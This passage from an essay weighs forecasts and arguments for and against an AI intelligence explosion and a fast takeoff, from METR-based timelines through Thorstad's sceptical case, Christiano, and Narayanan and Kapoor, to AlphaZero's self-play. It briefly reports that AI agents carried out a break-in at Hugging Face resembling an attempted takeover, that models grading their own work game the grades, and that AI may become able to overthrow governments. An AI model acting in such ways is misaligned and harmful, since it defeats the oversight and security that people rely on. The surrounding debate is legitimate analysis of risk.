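The largest revision came in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

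Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. The speed-up surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of one so large by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main result.

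The forecasts use different milestones, but their dates have clearly moved years later and then years earlier while the basic story stayed the same. The group revises its forecasts in response to evidence, but that evidence has done little to constrain the date. The latest revision depends heavily on one report about one company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the group's worry about AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates dramatically. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

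### Mathematics as a preview

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had expected AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of demonstrations by human experts in every field, and early in 2026 thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

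Patel changed position largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems, but they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks that AI improves this quickly in any field where a computer can check the answers and the AI can practise thousands of times, and that AI research is such a field.

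Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel grants this objection but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of solved problems may not help them much with that. AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, could therefore be worth more to them than to mathematicians.

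Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because its central idea was already in use. The example supports the claim that valuable combinations of known ideas can go unnoticed for years. It is weaker evidence that an AI would have recognised this one, because the right combination is much easier to pick out afterwards.

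The expected speed-up also comes from long hours. Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and could work through nights and weekends. Each automated researcher would therefore do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, responds to a reader's complaint that AI at work is nowhere near this good. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit videos for the podcast. But Patel argues that the forecast requires AI to excel only at AI research. Such an AI could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and its successors would be much more broadly capable.

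Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that an AI cannot game. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures. They can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Better learning methods also tend to carry over from one task to another. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

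These are reasonable measures, but some take far more resources to use than a proof checker. A computer can check a proof without training a new model, but testing a new training method requires experiments. Chan and colleagues warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

Wu also argues that much of the work is producing the right training data. Patel accepts that data is important, and commissioned a study which found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training since 2019 than better designs did. The improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating it artificially. AI researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to do it too. The study covered only initial training, and not the practice tasks that models learn from later. Patel expects automated engineers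 to build tens of thousands of times more of these tasks than exist today, but Peter McIntyre, whose company makes them, told Transformer that the work still depends heavily on scarce human experts.

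## The skeptical case against a runaway

A sceptic can accept that AI will automate AI research and still doubt that a runaway would follow. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the prediction that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons: the burden of proof, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits, and the slow growth of ability compared with its inputs. He argues that anyone who predicts a runaway needs much better arguments than Chalmers or Bostrom offered, though he does not claim that his reasons make one impossible.

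### The burden of proof

Extraordinary claims, which Thorstad defines as claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. Proponents of a runaway must show that very fast growth will last, not just that it is physically possible or even happening now. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model treated population growth as singular and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The world now has a little over 8 billion people, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the number would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

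The more growth someone predicts, the heavier their burden of proof. Thorstad argues against the prediction of a machine as far above people as people are above mice. Ten years of AI progress in one year would require far less growth. A low probability of a runaway would not settle what to do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that so large a risk deserves discussion even from people who think it very unlikely.

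Low expectations of AI also have a poor record. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points to a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust confident guesses about what AI cannot do, but it is weaker evidence for a runaway, because people were still directing the research that produced the result.

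*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds to the burden of proof on those who predict a runaway by arguing that sixty years of effort have produced no intelligence explosion. But for nearly all of that time no AI could do useful AI research, so those years couldn't test whether AI that improves itself would cause one.

### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

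The most famous case is the computer chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, examines Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It found that research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, the figure Thorstad cited against Bostrom.

AI systems doing research would face the same dwindling supply of easy discoveries as human researchers. Thorstad concedes that they would cope better with one cause of declining research productivity, the growing amount people must learn before they can contribute anything new. But he thinks the main cause is that the problems themselves get harder, which would still be true if AI did the research. Even a small rise in difficulty with each round of self-improvement would become very large over many rounds.

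The reply is that progress need not slow as research gets harder. Moore's law held throughout the period Bloom and his co-authors studied because the industry kept adding researchers. An eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14 percent more effort than the one before. Suppose AI research became harder at the same rate, and each doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues assume. The workforce would then double while the work grew by 14 percent, so each doubling would take a little over half as long as the last. In this simple model, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before.

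Nobody knows whether AI research resembles chip development in this respect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would take far more than ten times today's research effort, and expects AI to supply that effort. The writer Ramez Naam, whose arguments Noahpinion summarises, expects diminishing returns to outweigh the added effort.

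The historical evidence is also less clear than the eighteenfold figure suggests. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that other researchers dispute the general decline, some because they think the measurements are flawed and others because they think ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports that for chips, physical limits and rising costs act together and are hard to separate. As a counterexample, it reports that sequencing the first human genome cost about $2.7 billion, while sequencing one for research now costs less than $500.

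Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for the same pattern in computer science. They analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025, treated each noun that recurred in the abstracts as an idea, and tracked when it appeared and died out. The AlexNet image-recognition program of 2012 and the transformer of 2017 each raised the number of ideas the field could sustain. The number of active ideas then fell below the new limit, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They attribute this to big successes drawing researchers away from the alternatives that the next success would need. Researchers moved between branches of computer science about 919,000 times, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI.

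In this account, the difficulty depends partly on who is searching, whereas Thorstad attributes it mainly to the problems themselves. That could hold back automated research, since millions of copies of one model might all try the same things. But nouns in abstracts are a crude measure of discoveries, and leading companies don't publish much of their best work. AI also improved enormously during the years when published ideas seem to have been running out.

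### Bottlenecks

The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much faster it can make a whole process. If AI speeds up only the steps that take nine-tenths of the time, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, even if AI does those steps instantly. Thorstad expects several steps to be hard to speed up. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

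Waiting is another such step. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, adds the delays from clinical trials and regulation. Teslo compares medicine to housing, where builders have had better technology for decades but homes cost more than ever.

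These examples are convincing about medicine and physics, and AI's progress since 2017 has not made cells grow faster. They are less convincing about AI research, which takes place mostly on computers, although long training runs also slow it down. An AI could in principle become far better at designing AI while the drugs it had designed were still waiting for trials.

Even a ceiling of ten times the present speed would still allow the pace that Ord considers dangerous in itself. People also work around bottlenecks, as Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to another sceptic written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps fiftyfold. That number is a guess, but a sceptic who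 thinks the slow steps would cancel almost the whole gain also needs to give an estimate.

### Physical limits

Growth in nature stops when resources run out or it reaches a physical limit. Thorstad again uses chips as his example. Transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has.

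Physical limits rule out infinite growth, which few proponents of the runaway argument expect, but they don't establish how capable AI could become. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power, and better algorithms can raise ability without smaller transistors. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that a limit makes growth safe. AI could stop improving at a finite level and still be too powerful for human safeguards to contain.

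Kelly asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already at the maximum. In 2017 he could dismiss AI victories at chess and Go as narrow, but a ceiling at the human level is now harder to believe in, at least in mathematics. According to Williams, in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject.

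### Ability and its inputs

Thorstad's last reason is that ability grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of computer chess and Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power, and singular growth would require computing power to grow even faster.

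Kelly had put the point to Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity. Kurzweil agreed that each new level of ability takes an exponential increase in resources, so levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly reasonably took this to be nearly the opposite of an explosion.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and said nobody had yet named a plausible one. One candidate now is METR's measure of how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI completes half the time. Williams reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute doubles about every three and a half months. At the slower pace, task length grew roughly as the square root of effective compute, as Thorstad would predict. At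 the faster pace, the two have grown at about the same rate.

This weakens his objection but does not refute it. The measure covers mainly software, and the same progress might look linear on a different scale, as progress in chess does when measured by ratings. But linear progress is little reassurance, because it took chess programs past every human player.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

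Other sceptics think the argument misdescribes intelligence. Kelly denies that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could overtake people. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent, and that a squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do. He expects engineering trade-offs to prevent any machine from being best at everything, and he predicts a variety of new and alien kinds of mind. Mike Brock's *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, in Notes from the Circus, applies a similar objection to today's AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it. Brock objects that this assumes a scale with equal steps, which nobody has shown to exist.

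The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word. He likens the objection to a 2017 spoof paper. The spoof argued that no machine could be larger than a person, since things can be tall, wide or heavy in different combinations, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander also cites research in which a single statistical factor explains about 80 percent of the differences between AI models' scores on tests as varied as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

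That result is strong evidence against Kelly's expectation of many narrow machines. It is less useful for predicting a runaway, because the models in the study had broadly similar training, and an AI that had improved itself mainly at AI research might not follow the pattern. Kelly's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, as a doubt about whether all of an AI's abilities would rise together.

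### Bodies, cultures and simulations

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact never develop normal human intelligence. If circumstances matter this much, improving the brain alone soon stops helping, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up the rest of a factory.

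Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would dominate the world, and they do not. He thought no individual could build a human-level AI, because that takes a civilisation with its books, computers and billions of brains, and he concluded that no single AI could build a better one either.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings but denies that it must need a lot. He thinks the comparison with clever people fails because all humans have nearly the same brain. The smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. After three days of practice against itself, it played far better than humans, who had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations.

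Chollet's argument about civilisation has also aged badly because the modern case for a runaway involves millions of AI systems doing research, rather than a lone brain. They inherit human writing, use human tools and can build on one another's results, which is much closer to what Chollet meant by a civilisation. His description of AI systems as "hyper specialized" was fair in 2017 but is wrong now. His claim that the environment sets limits still stands, but in practice it has become the bottleneck objection.

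AlphaGo Zero had a great advantage because Go has simple, exact rules, so a computer can easily play millions of practice games. Before the deep-learning boom, the computer scientist Nick Szabo had argued that most of the world does not have such rules. A program that learns by trial and error in a simulation can learn about reality only as far as the simulation is accurate, and most simulations leave out too much. He gave the example of John Koza, who spent about twenty years using artificial evolution to generate inventions and ended up with roughly twenty useful ones, largely in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate.

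Szabo thought self-improvement would be especially hard to simulate. Someone has to run a changed learning program to find out whether it learns better. He therefore expected large gains where simulation is easy, small gains elsewhere, and no runaway.

Language models have proved part of this wrong. They learned a great deal about the world, without simulation, from text such as Wikipedia, which Szabo thought was nearly meaningless to a computer. His broader prediction has held up well, since AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The point about self-improvement also stands, because testing a new training method still means training a model.

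### Why the idea of a loop is so persuasive

Chollet's broadest argument is that self-improving systems are everywhere and do not explode. Better robots build better robots, empires use conquered wealth to conquer more, and rich investors have more money to invest. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that such loops exist but says improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

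Other familiar loops run into limits. If each person with a disease infects three others, cases multiply until about two-thirds of the population is immune. After that, each case leads on average to less than one new case, and the outbreak shrinks. In a market bubble, rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further, until no new buyers are left. As predators get faster, faster prey are more likely to survive, which in turn favours faster predators, but speed takes energy, and neither species gets faster indefinitely.

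People find the runaway argument convincing partly because an S-curve shows so little sign of flattening early on. In the standard model, a quantity that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling can grow a hundredfold and still keep 90 percent of its original growth rate. An observer would see self-reinforcing growth and hardly any sign of a limit. For the same reason, a sceptic cannot infer from the early curve that the limit is near. The size of the population sets an upper limit on how many people an epidemic can infect, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

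The comparison also leaves out speed. A nuclear explosion is a feedback loop that runs out of fuel, but it can destroy a city before it does. Chollet went too far in claiming that self-improving systems never achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky's counterexample in the MIRI reply is the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time because people kept finding substitutes for whatever ran short. But the economy takes decades to double, so its growth gives little support for a runaway. Feedback loops can be as fast as a bomb or as slow as a savings account, so knowing that AI research is one tells us very little about whether it would run away.

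### What a responsible sceptic can claim

Recent assessments by philosophers tend to reject the extreme version of the runaway but take a milder one seriously. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable", but describes it as credible that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

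Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism, the view that self-improvement may be slower than proponents of the runaway argument expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effect on the world more gradual. A responsible sceptic still admits that AI is progressing rapidly, and does not predict that progress is about to stall or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

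Williams is broadly sympathetic to this position, but he thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so sceptics must accept that they could be wrong, and governments and companies should plan for that possibility. He also thinks that even the best arguments give no reason to doubt the direction of change. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, an interview with Mounk, he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster.

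The evidence has moved against the sceptics mostly on what AI can do. The difficulty of finding new ideas and the slow steps in research are still as serious an obstacle to the loop sustaining its own acceleration as they were in 2017. Williams cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. Thorstad could accept that finding without giving up his argument, because growth could either accelerate further or soon level off after a single doubling of speed.

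## The view that AI will transform the world without a sudden leap

Others have defended in more detail the gradual revolution that Williams's responsible sceptic expects. They expect it to come through many systems and companies over years. They mostly accept that AI will help to build better AI, but doubt that one project could use that feedback loop to get far ahead of everyone else.

### Hanson's many small inventions

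Robin Hanson defended this view against Yudkowsky in a 2008 blog debate, published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in one AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson objected to the claim that the jump would be local as much as to the claim that it would be fast.

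Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarises Hanson's view that many people invent and improve technologies by building on one another's work, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. After some decades the world has changed, but nobody can name the moment when industrialisation happened. This growth is spread across the whole economy, because every inventor relies on thousands of others and cannot keep the benefits for long.

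Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep them secret and use them only to make better tools until it is ready to take over the world. Hanson thought an investor should not believe this business plan, because such cycles of mutual improvement are common and nearly always end quickly. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s and deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. The ideas spread and changed computing, but Engelbart's team never pulled far ahead of everyone else.

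Hanson also doubts that intelligence has a single secret for one team to discover. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that even an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. If strong AI needs thousands of separate skills, a project that finds a better way to do one of them still depends on other people for the rest.

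Hanson expected the first strong AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. His general picture has held up better, since today's AI came from decades of work by many universities and companies. But that picture depends on ideas spreading, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points to signs that the industry is sharing less of its knowledge. A company that kept its best AI for internal research would be following UberTool's plan with far better tools than Engelbart had.

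### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, proposed a test of the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If output starts at 100, it might reach 200 after four years and 400 a year later in Christiano's slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, it might grow at its usual pace to about 112 over the same four years, then more than double in the fifth.

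Even a "slow" transformation, in which world output doubles in four years, would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world as a whole has never grown at anything close to that rate. World output now grows at a little under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. China grew at roughly 10 percent a year during its long boom, but it was a single country catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

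Christiano chose the ratio of four to one partly because he thought no past acceleration had been so abrupt. Kokotajlo checked this against long-run estimates of world output in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts and found two possible exceptions, both around the rise of farming. Christiano conceded the mistake but remained somewhat sceptical of the numbers. The estimates for early history are largely guesses about population, combined with an assumption that output per person hardly changed.

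He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect. So before anyone builds an AI that could double world output in a year, somebody should have built one that could raise it by half. The same reasoning applies to recursive self-improvement, so an AI that improves itself slowly should come before one that does so quickly. He therefore expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive.

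Christiano thinks this reasoning has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He says he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff by arguments nearly as strong as those for expecting a sudden jump from nuclear weapons. The best argument he knows for one is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are not so different even though only humans have built a civilisation. If the last AI before the decisive one resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the next step would be a shock.

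He considers the comparison weak because evolution selected for the reproductive success of individuals, not for skill at research. AI companies train every model to be as useful as they can make it, so an AI at the equivalent stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Since 2018, companies have found valuable uses for AI systems that still fall well short of strong AI, which supports him on this point.

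Christiano also expects smooth progress because many people are working on AI. In a crowded field, somebody usually finds each small improvement soon after it becomes possible, so there is less room for a lone inventor to surprise the world, as can happen in a neglected field. But whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly one defines it. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, although plenty were working on balloons and airships. A new approach to AI could likewise start in an area that few people are working on. Christiano answers that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that in an important field investors notice them well before they surpass the older ones.

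### Gradual but fast

In Christiano's account, a "slow" takeoff can mean that the world changes sooner, because weaker AI systems start to transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. Readers naturally assume that "slow" means far off. Christiano's terms caused so much confusion that *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for dropping them and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

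Smooth progress can also be frightening. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, by Alexander, compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the one a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. Tom Davidson's earlier forecast, which Alexander was discussing, had AI going from 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

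After debating Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He now sees the matter as much more urgent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He told an audience in Toronto that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

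This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 test. World output has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast. World output is easy to define, but it lags behind what AI can do. If factories, mines and regulation held output back for several years after AI had become able to topple governments, the takeoff could still count as slow, which would be falsely reassuring because the world would already be in great danger.

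The argument from weaker versions has held up better than the test. Christiano says that the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the AI agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. If he is right, a weaker version of the dangerous behaviour did come first, but whether that helps depends on how long the stronger version takes to follow.

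### The gap between ability and use

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more confident that change will be slow. They call AI "normal", but they compare it to electricity and expect it to transform the economy. They expect this to take decades, because a more capable model changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. They describe limits on how fast every stage can go.

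Electricity is their main example. Factory owners first used it to replace the steam engine that drove all their machines through belts and gears, and they gained very little. The large gains came after they realised they could deliver power wherever they wanted and arrange the whole factory around the production line. That also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly affected the productivity statistics.

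Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it appeared accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The risk of harm can also slow a feedback loop, as it did with self-driving cars. Better cars could drive on more roads, which produced better data, which led to better cars. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because they couldn't safely learn from millions of crashes.

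Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring AI adoption by how many people have tried it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but they show that hundreds of millions of people can have access to a capability and not use it.

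In a July 2026 conference talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said his team had found that AI agents became far more capable over about two years, but that their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70 percent of tasks may get the same 70 percent right every time, which makes it useful for those tasks, or it may fail at random on any task, which makes it very hard to leave unsupervised. Most benchmarks do not distinguish between these two cases.

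The talk also addresses recursive self-improvement, which the original essay had barely discussed. Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like this breaks the link with the past. He takes the possibility seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence or put everyone out of work. The term could mean an AI that automatically tests small changes to its design and keeps the ones that work, or one that replaces the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those gains, but not much more creative. His judgment that language models were "nowhere close" to great human insights already looks less secure. BetaKit reports that, in Christiano's view, AI's advances in mathematics in October 2026 alone surpassed those of the previous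 decade.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander accepts that adoption is very hard but expects it to go faster. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between the first AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50 percent chance of under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most, and he thinks AI has spread faster than they did in nearly every way. He adds that a superintelligent AI might be very good at organising its own adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI an ordinary tool.

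The runaway argument can hold even if adoption is slow, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for any hospital or factory to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outside world limits how powerful such research can make an AI, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The Hugging Face break-in counts against the second claim, since it began during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit, in a footnote to the guide, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

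### Whether the difference matters

The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026 that people worry too much about which side of the debate is right. AI's progress in mathematics since 2023 has been enormous, yet nobody calls it an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at this rate, Smith expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years. It would then seem godlike to us whether or not there had been an intelligence explosion.

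Smith also doubts that steady progress in AI would produce steady change in the economy. A technology often has little effect on an industry until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting, and then productivity rises very quickly for a short time. Electrification and computer-controlled machines followed this pattern. Steady progress in AI could therefore feel like a series of sudden shocks to the people whose jobs it affects.

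Smith also argues, more pessimistically, that policy could do little about a real intelligence explosion. If some level of ability would trigger one, halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doubts that governments could arrange one. He also does not think safety research could keep up once the explosion had started.

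Smith is right that AI does not have to explode to be dangerous, and Ord and Christiano would agree. But the pace matters because it determines how much time people have to find and correct mistakes. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model and fix what it finds. It can finish before the next model if they arrive a year apart, but if they arrive a month apart, three more will have appeared by the time it has fixed the first, and the faulty model may have helped build them.

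A few extra years may also be more useful than Smith allows, depending on when they come. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the takeoff is more useful than time before it. An extra six months during the takeoff would let researchers study the systems that worry them, which they cannot do ten years in advance.

Christiano shares Smith's fear that people would struggle to slow an explosion once it started. He thinks companies and governments might not notice the danger in time, and that if a company did hold back a powerful system, someone might steal it. Unlike Smith, he concludes that developers should probably slow down now, while they build the security and oversight they would need in order to stop later.

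## Whether systems that train or modify themselves speed up or level off

Sceptics and believers disagree mainly about how later rounds of improvement would compare with earlier ones. Some systems have already gone through many rounds on a small scale, so one can check the claim of geometric growth against real results.

### AlphaZero's four hours

AlphaZero is the usual example of runaway learning. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It overtook the leading shogi program in under two hours.

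AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way, so its opponent is always exactly as good as it is. Training then adjusts the network to bring its forecasts closer to the actual result and its move choices closer to those of the search. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better moves for training the network.

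AlphaZero's training was a real feedback loop, and its gains levelled off. It overtook Stockfish at about step 300,000 of 700,000, when its rating curve was already flattening, and it gained little after that. Geometric growth in the odds of winning would appear as a straight line on the Elo scale, so the flattening curve means that even AlphaZero's odds of winning grew at less than a geometric rate.

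Chess may explain part of the bend in the curve. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so a nearly perfect player has few games left to win. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale. The curve is therefore poor evidence that learning in general flattens after a few hours, and it provides no evidence for unlimited acceleration.

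The four hours also required about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network, which processed almost three billion positions over the full run. The rules never changed, and every game ended with an exact score of win, draw or loss that required nothing beyond the computing.

Few tasks offer feedback that good. Chen and colleagues report that language models benefit from training on their own output in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. The method works less well on other tasks, and models that grade their own work learn to get high grades for work that isn't good. Sceptics quoted by Transformer see a catch-22, since today's models do not understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate the good practice data they would need to learn about them.

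### The price of a lower error

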